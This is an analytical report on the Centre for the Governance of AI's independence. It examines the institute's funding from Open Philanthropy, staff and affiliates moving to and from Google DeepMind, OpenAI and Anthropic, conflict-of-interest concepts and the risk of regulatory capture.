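# The Centre for the Governance of AI and its ties to AI companies and funders

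## What GovAI is and what independence means for a policy institute

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a nonprofit research institute that studies how governments and companies should handle advanced artificial intelligence. It publishes research, advises officials and AI companies, and trains people for careers in the field. It also has close ties to the industry it studies. Its founder now works at Google DeepMind, and former staff and fellows have gone to the largest AI companies. Its largest funder has been the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Supporters think these ties give GovAI knowledge and influence that an outsider could not get, while critics think they make it hard for GovAI to tell companies and funders things they don't want to hear.

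### From a Yale research group to a charity

GovAI began as a group that the political scientist Allan Dafoe started at Yale University in 2016. A Governance of AI Program followed at Oxford in 2017 and became GovAI in 2018. The new centre was part of the university's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale threats to human survival. GovAI left Oxford in 2021, when Dafoe had the chance to take a senior post at DeepMind and the university would not let him hold both jobs. Ben Garfinkel, a member of the original Yale group, took over and still leads it.

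GovAI has become independent twice, first of the University of Oxford and some years later of a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that legally houses a project with no registration of its own. This is why GovAI says on its website that it left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit, while its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls 2025 its "first full year as an independent organization". According to its *Privacy Policy*, GovAI is now an American public charity with a British subsidiary, which was incorporated on 7 August 2024 (Companies House, *Company Overview for CENTRE FOR THE GOVERNANCE OF AI (15883729)*). Neither change is much evidence about whether GovAI is independent of AI companies, which is what people argue about.

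### What GovAI does, and for whom

GovAI ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, including visitors, and its research team grew that year from 11 people to 17. The team studies a wide range of topics, including some that don't obviously favour anyone. Luca Righetti estimated that if AI enabled a further 10% of science graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Amelia Michael compared the cost of a data centre in the United States with one in the United Arab Emirates and found the totals similar.

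GovAI's advisory work raises questions about its independence. Much of it concerns safety frameworks, the policies companies publish on which model capabilities are too dangerous and what they will do when those capabilities appear. GovAI says that in 2025 its researchers gave companies feedback on these documents and helped policymakers understand them. In the same period Markus Anderljung, then its director of policy and research, served as a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which spells out how companies can meet their duties under EU law. A small institute was advising companies on their own rules while one of its leaders helped write the public ones. That could be a very good use of scarce expertise, but an unspoken loyalty to one side would matter a lot in such a position.

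GovAI's other large activity is training. Applications for its three-month fellowships rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025, for between 74 and 81 places (the annual report gives both figures). About 60% of alumni hold a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish, some in government and some at AI companies.

Advising industry is part of GovAI's stated purpose. Charity Navigator's *CENTRE FOR THE GOVERNANCE OF AI INC*, an entry in a directory of American charities, gives the mission as support for decisions by "private and public institutions" about AI. In early 2019, while still at Oxford, GovAI already described itself as an adviser to governments and industry leaders. A critic therefore needs a more specific complaint than that GovAI advises companies.

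### The companies, the funder and the movement behind the funder

The three companies that matter most here are Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind is Google's London-based AI laboratory and develops the Gemini models. OpenAI, based in San Francisco, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. All three are frontier developers, meaning companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and all three have a large commercial stake in what governments require of them.

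Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its listed grants to GovAI include several for general support, which a recipient can spend as it sees fit.

Open Philanthropy grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with a given amount of money or effort. Many of them came to believe that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, and that few people were working to prevent it, so additional money or work would do an unusual amount of good. This reasoning motivated much of the early funding for AI safety.

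The effective altruism movement is closely knit. For a time after its split from Oxford, GovAI worked in the same building as the Centre for Effective Altruism, and one of the movement's funds was among GovAI's first donors. People in the movement also share a view about which problems are important. An institute that shares this view with its main funder may never receive instructions from the funder, because it would have chosen the same topics anyway. Whether that counts as independence depends on how the word is defined.

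### Four kinds of independence

A policy institute can be independent in its funding, personnel, governance and judgement. It can have some of these kinds of independence without the others.

A policy institute is financially independent if no single funder could badly hurt it by withdrawing. Suppose GovAI has finished a paper arguing that Open Philanthropy's favourite policy idea does not work, and its largest grant is up for renewal in two months. GovAI might delay the paper for another round of review even if nobody at the funder asked it to. GovAI has a written policy of taking no donations from for-profit organisations, set out in an older document that names its former fiscal sponsor. According to the same document, most of its money up to then had come from Open Philanthropy. Refusing company money protects GovAI from companies' influence but leaves it with fewer alternatives to its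 main funder.

Personnel ties concern where people have worked and where they hope to work next. For example, a researcher on a one-year contract might have to review the safety framework of a company she would like to join afterwards. She could call the framework vague or say that it "would benefit from further detail". Both statements would be true, and she may not notice herself choosing between them. Friendship has the same effect as ambition, and both are common in a field this small. In November 2026, GovAI's *Team* page listed four affiliates (people in its network whose main job is usually elsewhere) who work at Google DeepMind, including Dafoe.

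Independence of governance concerns who can overrule the staff. The standard test case is a paper that the director wants to publish and that criticises a company where a board member works. Independence then depends on whether the board member can see the draft, argue against it, or later vote on the director's pay. The usual remedy is recusal, in which the conflicted member steps out of the decision. GovAI came close to this situation when Dafoe chaired its advisory board while working at DeepMind. None of the four directors on the November 2026 list has a frontier developer as the listed employer.

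The fourth kind is independence of judgement, the ability to reach an unwelcome conclusion and say it. Suppose two researchers find that their evidence supports moving release decisions from companies to a regulator. Their grant is safe, neither wants a company job and no director has a stake. They still hesitate, because everyone they respect in the field thinks the idea is naive. If they move the recommendation to a footnote for that reason, they have lost independence of judgement while keeping the other three kinds. A researcher can also have independence of judgement without financial independence, for example by writing something damning about the company that pays their entire salary.

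Readers care most about independence of judgement, and the other three kinds matter mostly because they protect it. Judgement is also the hardest to observe. Accounts show who funds an institute, CVs show where people have worked, and a charity has to name its directors, but the only record of judgement is the work itself. People arguing about GovAI's independence therefore tend to start with a list of its ties, and then still have to show whether those ties influenced its papers.

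### Why a conflict of interest is not proof of bias

Medicine has debated conflicts of interest for longer than AI policy has. Its standard definition, from the US Institute of Medicine, is a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgement about a primary one. For a policy institute, the primary interest is accurate advice that serves the public. Secondary interests include money and, as *Conflict of interest in Health Technology Assessment decisions* notes, professional advancement and the wish to favour friends.

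The definition describes a conflict of interest as a risk, so a conflict exists before anyone has done anything. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* states explicitly that no particular behaviour is required. A judge who owns shares in the defendant's company has a conflict even if she would rule with perfect fairness, and she steps aside because nobody else can check her motives. Similarly, GovAI can have conflicts of interest without its work being biased. Inferring bias from a conflict is a mistake, and treating personal integrity as proof against a conflict is just as common a mistake. Honest people with a conflict tend to feel insulted and vouch for their own integrity, which doesn't remove the conflict.

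Conflicts of interest also differ in size. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines* describes the Institute of Medicine's approach, which is to judge a conflict by how likely the secondary interest is to do damage and how serious that damage would be. Damage is more likely when the secondary interest is more valuable, the relationship is more extensive and the person has more discretion. Think tank researchers have a lot of discretion. A drug trial has a protocol and a pre-specified outcome, while a policy researcher chooses the question, the evidence and the recommendation, and could defend many different choices at each stage. By this standard, an affiliate who comments once on a draft has a small conflict, and a director who depends on one funder for most of the budget has a larger one, however decent everyone involved may be.

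Researchers disagree about whether a person's beliefs can be a conflict of interest, and the answer determines how much GovAI's connection to effective altruism matters to its independence. *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition* includes beliefs among the secondary interests that may sway research. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues against this broader definition, because training, a job and a personal interest in a topic are part of being a researcher and are distinct from conflicts. The narrower definition seems better here. If beliefs were conflicts, everyone who works on AI policy would have one, including GovAI's critics, and the term would no longer distinguish between them. A researcher who thinks AI could be catastrophic holds a view that others can argue with, and she would have a conflict if her next grant depended on keeping it.

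### The fear behind the dispute: regulatory capture

GovAI's independence matters beyond research ethics because the institute influences rules. The larger fear is regulatory capture, in which policy comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Like several other works, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) regards AI as prone to capture, because it finds the risk greater where technology moves fast, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that capture need not involve corruption.

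A dispute from September 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell capture from good sense. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that the leading laboratories could coordinate on safety standards. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's digest, US Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He also warned of "moat digging". Ferguson could be right about the effect on competitors even if Amodei was sincere.

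GovAI writes no laws, so the worry is about its influence on regulators. Regulators need technical knowledge that companies hold. If an institute picks up a company's assumptions along with its facts and passes both on under a charity's name, the regulator may trust them more than if they came from a lobbyist. This would be a version of what scholars call information capture, where regulated firms gain control over decisions through the information they supply.

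*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for information capture in 2,664 public comments on 40 American federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. The study gives little support to the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. It leaves open whether capture happens in private briefings or when institutes choose what to study, which are the routes that matter for GovAI.

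### What evidence of bias would look like

A policy institute's agreement with a company is weak evidence that it lacks independence, because companies and the public sometimes want the same thing. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's point that a rule which matches one group's preferences does not by itself show capture. The same is true of a paper that matches a company's preferences. Better evidence would come from the institute's choice of topics, the strength of its conclusions and its disclosure of ties.

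Avoiding certain topics is the most worrying sign that an institute lacks independence, and the hardest to establish. A team of 17 researchers doesn't have time to cover most of its field, so a missing topic is weak evidence of avoidance. The evidence is stronger if comparable institutes without company ties cover the topic, if GovAI has the right people for it, and if the topic would embarrass a company or funder. It would be stronger still if GovAI had worked on the topic and dropped it soon after forming a tie with a company or funder.

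A softened conclusion is easier to detect, at least in principle, because one could compare a draft with the published version, or an author's solo work with what the same author writes alongside company employees. But a criticism that disappears after a company has read the draft may have been wrong, and outside comments are meant to correct such errors. Changes that nearly always favour the company, with no new fact to explain them, would be stronger evidence of influence. One could also check which sources an institute cites. Congressional committees and think tanks aligned with the two American parties cite largely different science, and only 5% of the papers in one analysis that Tran and colleagues describe drew citations from both sides. A similar count could show whether an institute relies on company research where other research exists.

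Undisclosed ties are the easiest to find, because a reader can check whether a paper says who employs its authors, who paid for it and who commented on it. A paper that leaves out its ties may still reach the right conclusion, but readers can't give it less weight because of them. A habit of leaving out only the awkward ties would suggest that somebody knew they could look bad.

Even a thorough search of this kind could miss bias, because a paper that nobody proposed leaves no draft. A verdict of "no bias found" should therefore be tentative, but a missing paper is still not evidence of bias.

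GovAI's ties to companies and funders raise two questions. One is whether they made its work more useful by providing facts, access or influence it would otherwise have lacked. The other is whether they biased what it studied or what it was willing to conclude. Both can be true of the same paper, though people often argue as if one ruled out the other. For example, a researcher who learns from a friend at a company how it really tests its models may write a much better paper, but leave out a paragraph that would have caused trouble for the friend.

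## Who moved between GovAI and Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

### Dafoe's move to DeepMind

GovAI's closest tie to an AI company is through its founder, Allan Dafoe. In 2021, Oxford refused to let him combine his post there with one at DeepMind. According to GovAI, its status as an Oxford research centre depended on the dual appointment, so it decided to become a nonprofit.

GovAI said that DeepMind's job offer to its director prompted it to leave its university and become a nonprofit. But it had considered becoming a nonprofit before the offer, partly to reduce administrative overhead, and most of its members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. The offer probably determined when GovAI left, and the other reasons made leaving easier.

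GovAI's announcement gives no reason for Oxford's ruling. Oxford may have judged that the two jobs conflicted, or it may simply have wanted its staff's full working week. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Allan Dafoe* has since described him as both a visiting fellow there and a director at Google DeepMind. A visiting fellow has much less power than the head of a centre, so Oxford could have worried about conflicts in 2021 and still have welcomed him back as a visiting fellow.

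After 2021, Dafoe's role at GovAI shrank while his job at DeepMind grew. GovAI first announced that he would stay on as a co-leader. A reader commented on the announcement that regulation can affect the share price of Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, and asked how a co-leader employed by DeepMind would influence GovAI's research on regulation. By GovAI's 2022 relaunch, Ben Garfinkel led the organisation as acting director and Dafoe was its president, a role that GovAI described as advising the organisation and collaborating on research. The reader's objection may or may not have influenced this change.

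Dafoe was by then head of DeepMind's Long-Term AI Strategy and Governance Team. IGCC's *Allan Dafoe*, a profile from a University of California institute that studies conflict and cooperation, also gives his rank as senior staff research scientist. By July 2024 he was Director of Frontier Safety and Governance at Google DeepMind. Dafoe wrote in *Select Recorded Talks* that he oversaw tests for dangerous capabilities, risk assessment and mitigation protocols, and strategy, policy and governance for frontier AI. GovAI's *Allan Dafoe*, a profile page from when he held that post, calls him an affiliate and former director. The November 2026 list still includes him as an affiliate and gives his Google DeepMind title as Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance.

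The duties Dafoe described in 2024 overlap heavily with GovAI's work. GovAI advises companies on safety frameworks, and he oversaw risk assessment and mitigation at Google DeepMind, which has such a framework. A GovAI researcher who found fault with Google DeepMind's approach would quite possibly have been criticising the work of her institute's founder. She could also have asked him directly how the approach worked.

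### The other moves

At least seven other people from GovAI's staff or network have taken jobs at the three companies. One current GovAI researcher previously worked at OpenAI.

| Person | From | To | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | Co-founder and leader of GovAI | OpenAI, then the UK AI Security Institute as chief technology officer | In the government post by November 2025 |
| Anne le Roux | GovAI, operations manager and later head of partnerships | Anthropic, chief of staff to the president | Early 2023 |
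| Emma Bluemke | GovAI, research manager | Anthropic, building new programmes | About early 2024 |
| Anton Korinek | GovAI, economics of AI lead | Anthropic, advisory council and then economic research team | June 2025, then by March 2026 |
| Jide Alaga | METR, policy staff; earlier a co-author of GovAI research | Google DeepMind, research scientist | By June 2026 |
| Joslyn Barnhart | GovAI, applied research lead | Google DeepMind, senior research scientist | Between 2022 and November 2026 |
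| Toby Shevlane | GovAI, research fellow | DeepMind, then Mantic, an AI forecasting company he co-founded | Between 2022 and November 2026 |
| Sam Manning | Research at OpenAI | GovAI, now senior research fellow | About March 2024 |

The first people to move from GovAI to Anthropic had mostly run the organisation rather than written its policy advice. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) lists three notable departures, including le Roux and Bluemke, who both went to Anthropic. Le Roux had helped set up the new organisation after GovAI left Oxford. Bluemke had managed research for about two years and had built up the fellowship from a cohort of four with very little structure. The third, Lennart Heim, a leading researcher on how governments could use computing hardware to regulate AI, went to RAND, an American research institute. Le Roux's move is weak evidence for the concern that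 GovAI's researchers write with a future employer in mind. The moves of Barnhart, Shevlane and Korinek are more relevant to it because all three did research.

Anton Korinek moved from GovAI to Anthropic gradually. An economics professor at the University of Virginia, he led GovAI's work on the economics of AI from the relaunch, and JVI's *Anton Korinek*, a 2024 biography, still lists him in that role. While he held it, he gave evidence to a US Senate forum on how advanced AI might affect jobs. His business school, UVA Darden (2025), reported in June that he would work with Anthropic on a new council to help assess AI's economic impact. He saw this partly as a way to inform the company about the "economic implications of what they are creating". By March 2026, Anthropic had announced that he was joining its economic research team, on leave from the university, to study how AI might reshape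 economic activity. GovAI's November 2026 list doesn't include him.

None of this suggests that Korinek's work at GovAI favoured Anthropic, but it does show how hard it can be to tell when a tie to a company began. To judge whether an author was already close to a company when writing a paper, a reader would need to know when the two began discussing a job. People rarely publish that, and the start date on a CV may be a year later.

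According to GovAI's *Jide Alaga*, Alaga worked on policy at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, before joining Google DeepMind's safety and alignment team. His publications include a rubric for grading companies' safety frameworks and a scheme under which developers who find dangerous capabilities in their models would pause together. That Google DeepMind still hired him is slight evidence against the idea that researchers who criticize AI companies lose their chance of a job at one. But one hire can't show how the company treats critics in general, and its safety staff may well have liked both papers.

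Sam Manning, who studies AI's effect on work, is the only clear candidate for a move from an AI company to GovAI. According to his GovAI page, he "previously conducted research at OpenAI". But The Org, a site that collects staff profiles, lists him at OpenResearch from May 2018 to March 2024, where he worked on a large trial of guaranteed income. He may have done research with OpenAI without being its employee. If so, the table contains no confirmed case of a company employee who left to join GovAI's staff.

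On this evidence, far more people have moved from GovAI to AI companies than from the companies to GovAI. A search for bias should therefore look more at staff who might want a job at a company than at staff who are still loyal to a former employer. Someone who leaves GovAI for a company takes its ideds there, gives former colleagues a friend at the company, and shows them that it hires people like them. Staff who come from a company may bring inside knowledge, old loyalties and perhaps shares.

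### Where the trainees went

GovAI's training programmes have produced many more potential recruits for AI companies than its own staff could. The three-month fellowship took 12 people in 2022, 24 in 2023 and about 80 in 2025. The Research Scholar programme, which offers one-year visiting positions, supported 15 people in 2025.

GovAI says that some of its 2025 fellows went into government at the UK AI Security Institute, and that others went into industry at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum, which the large AI companies set up to work together on safety. Others joined nonprofits such as the SafeAI Forum, the Institute for Law and AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. Scholars who left that year went to the AI Security Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (a British think tank) and Microsoft. Claire Dennis, a former scholar, works on AI governance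 at Microsoft, according to *Alumni outcomes*, a page from ERA, another fellowship she attended. Earlier fellows had gone to OpenAI and the AI Now Institute, a well-known critic of large technology companies.

GovAI uses its alumni's jobs at AI companies to attract applicants. *Summer Fellowship 2025* mentions DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as places where alumni have gone, and *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* lists the same three companies alongside governments, think tanks and universities. This is ordinary recruitment, but it may affect who applies, since a person who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason to choose a programme that mentions it.

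A list of destinations doesn't show how many people went to each, and neither does GovAI's figure of about 60% of alumni in longer-term governance jobs after a year. Most of the others are studying, in temporary posts or working in another field. Of the roughly 60 in every 100 alumni who have a longer-term governance job, three could work at AI companies, or 30 could. If it were three, the fellowship would mostly train people for governments and nonprofits and occasionally lose someone to industry. If it were 30, the fellowship would be one of the companies' main sources of policy staff.

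Without that breakdown, it is also impossible to tell whether the share of alumni joining companies is changing. The fellowship more than doubled in size in 2025, so the number of alumni at companies could rise even if the share fell. And without figures from similar programmes, nobody can say whether GovAI sends unusually many people to industry, or whether those people would have gone there anyway. GovAI could probably answer some of these questions, because it has built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers, which it plans to use for outreach, selection and career support. It could publish a table of employers by type and year without naming anyone, which would give both sides of the argument data where they now rely on anecdotes.

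The best outside data are limited. *Where Do AI Safety Fellows Go*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, uses LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including 118 from GovAI. Its preliminary results suggest that about 80% of alumni across the nine programmes still work in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. This is some evidence against a pipeline into industry, but the results are not specific to GovAI, and some of the data were extracted quickly with AI tools. The profiles also cover perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, and those who don't mention a fellowship on LinkedIn may have different jobs from those who do. The analysis does not yet examine which fellowships feed which AI laboratories, a question left for later work.

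### The affiliate list

GovAI's affiliates are a different group from its former staff, though some people belong to both. The November 2026 list has 24 affiliates and two adjunct fellows. Four of these 26 people work at Google DeepMind. GovAI lists none of the 26 as currently working at OpenAI or Anthropic, and only Leung's entry mentions past work at either.

The four at Google DeepMind are Dafoe, Barnhart, William Isaac and Andrew Trask. Dafoe and Barnhart were on GovAI's core team at the relaunch. Isaac, who heads ethics research at Google DeepMind, and Trask, who also leads an organisation called OpenMined, were already affiliates then. So only two of the four held a GovAI post and were later listed as company employees.

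Four is better read as a minimum. Schmidt Sciences' page *Atoosa Kasirzadeh* describes the philosopher, who is on GovAI's list, as both a part-time research scientist at Google DeepMind and a GovAI research affiliate. GovAI's *Atoosa Kasirzadeh* mentions only her professorship at Carnegie Mellon University. The part-time job may have ended, or GovAI may have recorded only her main employer. If she still has the job, the count is five of 26. The count can also change within months, since Alaga's profile still called him an affiliate in June 2026 but he is not on the November list.

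GovAI now discloses more about its affiliates than it used to. When it relaunched in 2022, it named 18 affiliates without saying where any of them worked. Nine of them are still on the list, which now includes their jobs. The list also shows that Michael Aird, an affiliate, directs the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which funded GovAI in 2025.

Even a perfect list of affiliates would omit some of GovAI's contact with companies, because people can take part in its work without becoming affiliates. At an event in GovAI's London office in November 2025, Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind gave a talk and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who works on international policy at Anthropic, sat on a panel. Neither is on the November 2026 list. The zero beside Anthropic is therefore not evidence that GovAI and Anthropic have little to do with each other, especially as le Roux, Bluemke and Korinek all moved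 to Anthropic.

### Why the three kinds of tie carry different pressures

A salaried employee of an AI company has the most to lose by opposing it. Her income comes from the company, she may own shares in it, and she may need its approval before she publishes. Miles Brundage, a GovAI affiliate at the relaunch, left OpenAI in 2024 partly because of limits like these. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that he wanted "more freedom to publish" and more independence, although he still thought OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work. He was a senior and well-known researcher, so a junior employee would probably feel the limits more.

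Affiliation alone gives GovAI little influence over a person. In 2021 GovAI expected most of its collaborators to have another employer, receive no pay from GovAI and have no close manager there. An affiliate who falls out with GovAI loses the affiliation and perhaps some friends. An affiliate's employer is more likely to influence GovAI's staff and trainees through the affiliate, for example through supervision. Each fellow has a supervisor from either the staff or the affiliate network, so a fellow who wanted to study how Google tests its models could in principle have a supervisor who works at Google DeepMind. If the supervisor talked her out of a question, she would find it hard to tell whether the question was bad or embarrassing to Google.

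Former trainees who now work at AI companies have weaker ties to GovAI than Dafoe or current affiliates do. They spent three months or a year there, and GovAI no longer has a say over their work. Any pressure the companies put on their GovAI research came while they were writing it and wondering where they would work next. Now they are mainly contacts. GovAI wants to stay in touch with them. It held its first alumni reunion in 2025 and then advertised for a head of community and partnerships, whose job would include much more alumni engagement.

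One person can have several of these ties at once. Dafoe founded GovAI, is one of its affiliates and draws a salary from Google DeepMind. As the founder, he has a standing among GovAI's staff that the word "affiliate" doesn't convey. A count of "people with links to AI companies" would treat him the same as a former fellow who did one project in Oxford and has had no contact with GovAI since.

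## The case that access to companies makes the research useful

GovAI's leaders see contact with AI companies as a way to learn how the companies work and to influence what they do. Ben Garfinkel, who runs GovAI, has made parts of this case in its annual reports. Allan Dafoe made other parts before and after he joined DeepMind, and a Google DeepMind researcher who isn't on GovAI's staff has given it some support.

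### The argument

Garfinkel wrote in GovAI's 2025 annual report that decision-makers often lack essential facts even about current AI systems, such as how much they raise productivity and whether they already make any form of terrorism easier. Companies hold some of these facts. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a paper with authors from both GovAI and Google DeepMind, Kolt, Hadfield and colleagues (2024) note that organisations building frontier systems have significant access to the information others need to reduce the risks. For example, a company knows how its unreleased model did on a test for dangerous capabilities, how long the test took and whether anyone delayed a launch because of the result, while outsiders may learn only what the company chooses to publish.

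Advice that ignores how companies work may be impossible to carry out. Suppose an institute assumes that models change twice a year and recommends that a company repeat all its safety tests after every change. If the company changes its model every week and the tests take a month, it will ignore the recommendation or find a narrower meaning for "change". Rohin Shah, who leads work on safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, made a related point in an interview with Rob Wiblin in December 2025. He thinks getting safety work done within a frontier company's competing constraints is a bigger challenge than figuring out what work to do.

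If Shah is right, a researcher who has read every published paper may still lack the most useful knowledge. But insiders don't always support what GovAI does with its access. Shah also thinks that people who care about safety should stop chasing commitments from companies, and much of GovAI's advice is about those commitments. A company would also say "we can't do that here" whether a rule was impossible or just expensive to follow, and an outsider needs quite a lot of access to tell which.

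Someone then has to carry the knowledge between companies and governments. An essay on the website of the Future of Humanity Institute, GovAI's former home at Oxford, argues that advising policymakers takes expertise in both the relevant technology and particular policy areas, such as competition law. Few people have both. Garfinkel calls expertise inside key institutions, especially government bodies, "uncomfortably scarce". Jade Leung is an example of the kind of person needed. She went from GovAI to OpenAI, where she saw how a company makes decisions, and then to the UK AI Security Institute, where she works for a government that has to judge those decisions.

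Companies are also among the decision-makers worth influencing. In *AI Governance* (2020), Dafoe defined the field as concerned with how people make decisions about AI and which institutions would help them decide well. By this definition, a company deciding whether to release a model is as much a part of AI governance as a parliament voting on a law. In February 2025 Dafoe told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, how he had applied this idea himself. While running GovAI, he also informally advised DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and its co-founder Shane Legg. He thought his advice could have a lot of impact, but that "it helps to be inside the company", where he would understand its decisions better and could advise many more of the people who made them.

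Dafoe's second reason has little to do with access. He wants to help decision-makers who have the right character for the job, and he considers Hassabis and Legg extremely impressive in their wisdom and concern for safety. Someone could accept the rest of the argument and reject this reason, which depends on a judgement of two people most readers will never meet. It is also a reason to help one particular company, whereas GovAI's stated mission is to help decision-makers in general.

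### Can advice change what a company does?

The argument assumes that companies can act on good advice. In *Akash's Shortform*, a post on an internet forum, Akash gives two reasons to doubt this. He says that people at AI companies have already thought a lot about advanced AI, so an adviser has less to teach them, and that competitive pressure dominates what the companies do. He thinks work with governments is more promising because they are still unsure what to do. He was writing about jobs at the companies, and allowed that some could matter a great deal, but both reasons also apply to outside advisers.

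Dafoe's academic work partly supports the second reason. He argues that when one group gains an advantage from a technology, competition eventually pushes the others to adopt it or lose out. A chief executive might therefore agree with everything in a GovAI memo and still release a model because a rival is about to release one. Dafoe replies that individuals matter most at pivotal moments, and he thinks the development of AI is one.

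The value of advising companies depends on how much freedom competition leaves them. A company probably has enough freedom to define a threshold more clearly or let an outside reviewer check its compliance. It has much less freedom to delay its main product by six months on its own, whereas a government can impose that delay on every company in its jurisdiction. The argument for advising companies is therefore stronger when the proposed change would not put a company far behind its competitors.

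### What GovAI says it has done for companies

GovAI's advice to companies grew after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where frontier developers committed to writing safety frameworks. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), its researchers gave feedback to "some of these companies" on their frameworks. That November, GovAI and the UK AI Security Institute also held a conference on the commitments. About 100 people from the companies that had signed, universities and civil society attended, and speakers gave talks on 51 papers.

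The contact continued in 2025. In February, GovAI held a closed reception in Paris on the role of outside organisations in safety frameworks, under the Chatham House Rule, which lets guests repeat what they hear but not say who said it. GovAI says it received more requests for its researchers' advice that year, both from companies writing safety and security policies and from government bodies writing public policy. Its risk management team expected to focus much of its 2026 research on how companies could comply with new legal requirements, such as those in California, New York and the EU. GovAI's website now lists "bespoke analysis" for governments and the private sector alongside its published research.

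GovAI is the only source for the claims about feedback and rising demand. Its annual reports don't name the companies it advised, count the requests or identify a passage that changed as a result. "A growing number of requests" could mean a rise from five to eight or from 50 to 200. GovAI may have a good reason for withholding these details, since a company will show a draft more readily to someone who won't talk about it afterwards. But the argument for access lacks its best evidence without them. One example of a company tightening a threshold because a GovAI researcher had found a flaw in it would be stronger evidence than several years of general statements. GovAI could ask companies for permission to publish its comments a year later, or a company could thank GovAI by name in its framework.

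Confidentiality also makes research less useful to everyone else. A researcher who has read a company's draft in confidence can write a better paper but can't cite the draft, so readers have to trust her. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers instead report safety-critical information to people in government, industry and civil society. If this worked well, private access would matter less, because many more researchers would have the facts. People from GovAI and Google DeepMind helped write the proposal, which counts slightly in favour of both organisations.

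### What GovAI says it has done for governments

GovAI's government work is more varied and somewhat easier to check. The United Kingdom held the first global AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and GovAI says it gave British policymakers "extensive advice" that year. It wrote several memos, lent staff to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and spoke at the summit. Garfinkel and his colleague Lennart Heim also published a post on what the summit should try to achieve. In 2024, GovAI staff spent time at both the department and the AI Security Institute, and GovAI and the institute published joint papers on safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting.

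In 2024 Markus Anderljung became a vice-chair for the EU's Code of Practice, in a role covering models that EU law treats as posing a systemic risk. Other GovAI staff gave opinions on the scope of the AI Act through the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In 2025 Alan Chan, a GovAI researcher, began engaging with a second code, on telling people when they are dealing with an AI system.

GovAI has also lent two people to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, to support its Strategic Foresight Unit. Jonas Freund of GovAI worked with the OECD to lead a survey of experts on thresholds for advanced AI systems. The experts generally agreed that several stakeholders should set the thresholds, which goes against the interests of any company that wants to set its own.

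GovAI's annual reports are also the source for these roles, but the Commission, the British department and the OECD know who worked with them and could contradict a false claim. The memos are more like the company feedback, because only GovAI and the officials know what was in them. Even an undisputed role shows only that a government wanted someone's help. A vice-chair may have had a lot of influence on the text or none, and GovAI doesn't say which of Anderljung's suggestions were adopted.

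### Citations and other signs of uptake

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, cites a GovAI piece on what success would look like for the French AI summit. The citation is a sign that officials read GovAI's work, though it does not show that any government acted on it.

GovAI makes larger claims about two papers from 2023. It says that expert testimony to both houses of the US Congress cited *Frontier AI Regulation*, as did the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety, and it links to the testimony and the report. It also says, without giving links, that *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* came up in the trilogue, the final negotiations between EU institutions on the AI Act, and was to form the basis of an OECD report.

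GovAI says that the US government was exploring measures discussed in its papers, including "know your customer" rules, which would make sellers of computing power check who their buyers are. The government document it links to dates from January 2021, well before GovAI's paper on the subject. GovAI doesn't claim to have given the government the idea, though a hurried reader could easily get that impression. The paper may still have helped officials design a rule they already wanted, and research is often useful in this way.

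### How much of the influence needed company access

The work GovAI describes varies a lot in how much it depended on companies.

| Activity | Did it need company access? | What could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on safety frameworks | Yes, especially for unpublished drafts | Very little |
| 2023 survey of experts, including company staff | Partly, to get answers from company staff | The published results |
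| Vice-chair role for the EU Code | Helpful, perhaps not necessary | The appointment, but not its effect |
| Secondments to the UK and OECD | No | The postings |
| Memos to UK officials in 2023 | Unclear | Little, unless someone releases them |
| Article on the French summit | No | The article and the UN agency's citation |

The 2023 survey is probably the best example of access leading to research that everyone can use. GovAI asked experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 statements on what companies developing very advanced AI should do, and says it shared the results widely with policymakers in the EU and UK. A group without contacts at the companies could have written the same questionnaire but might have received far fewer replies from them, and policymakers would then have learned less about what the industry's staff would accept.

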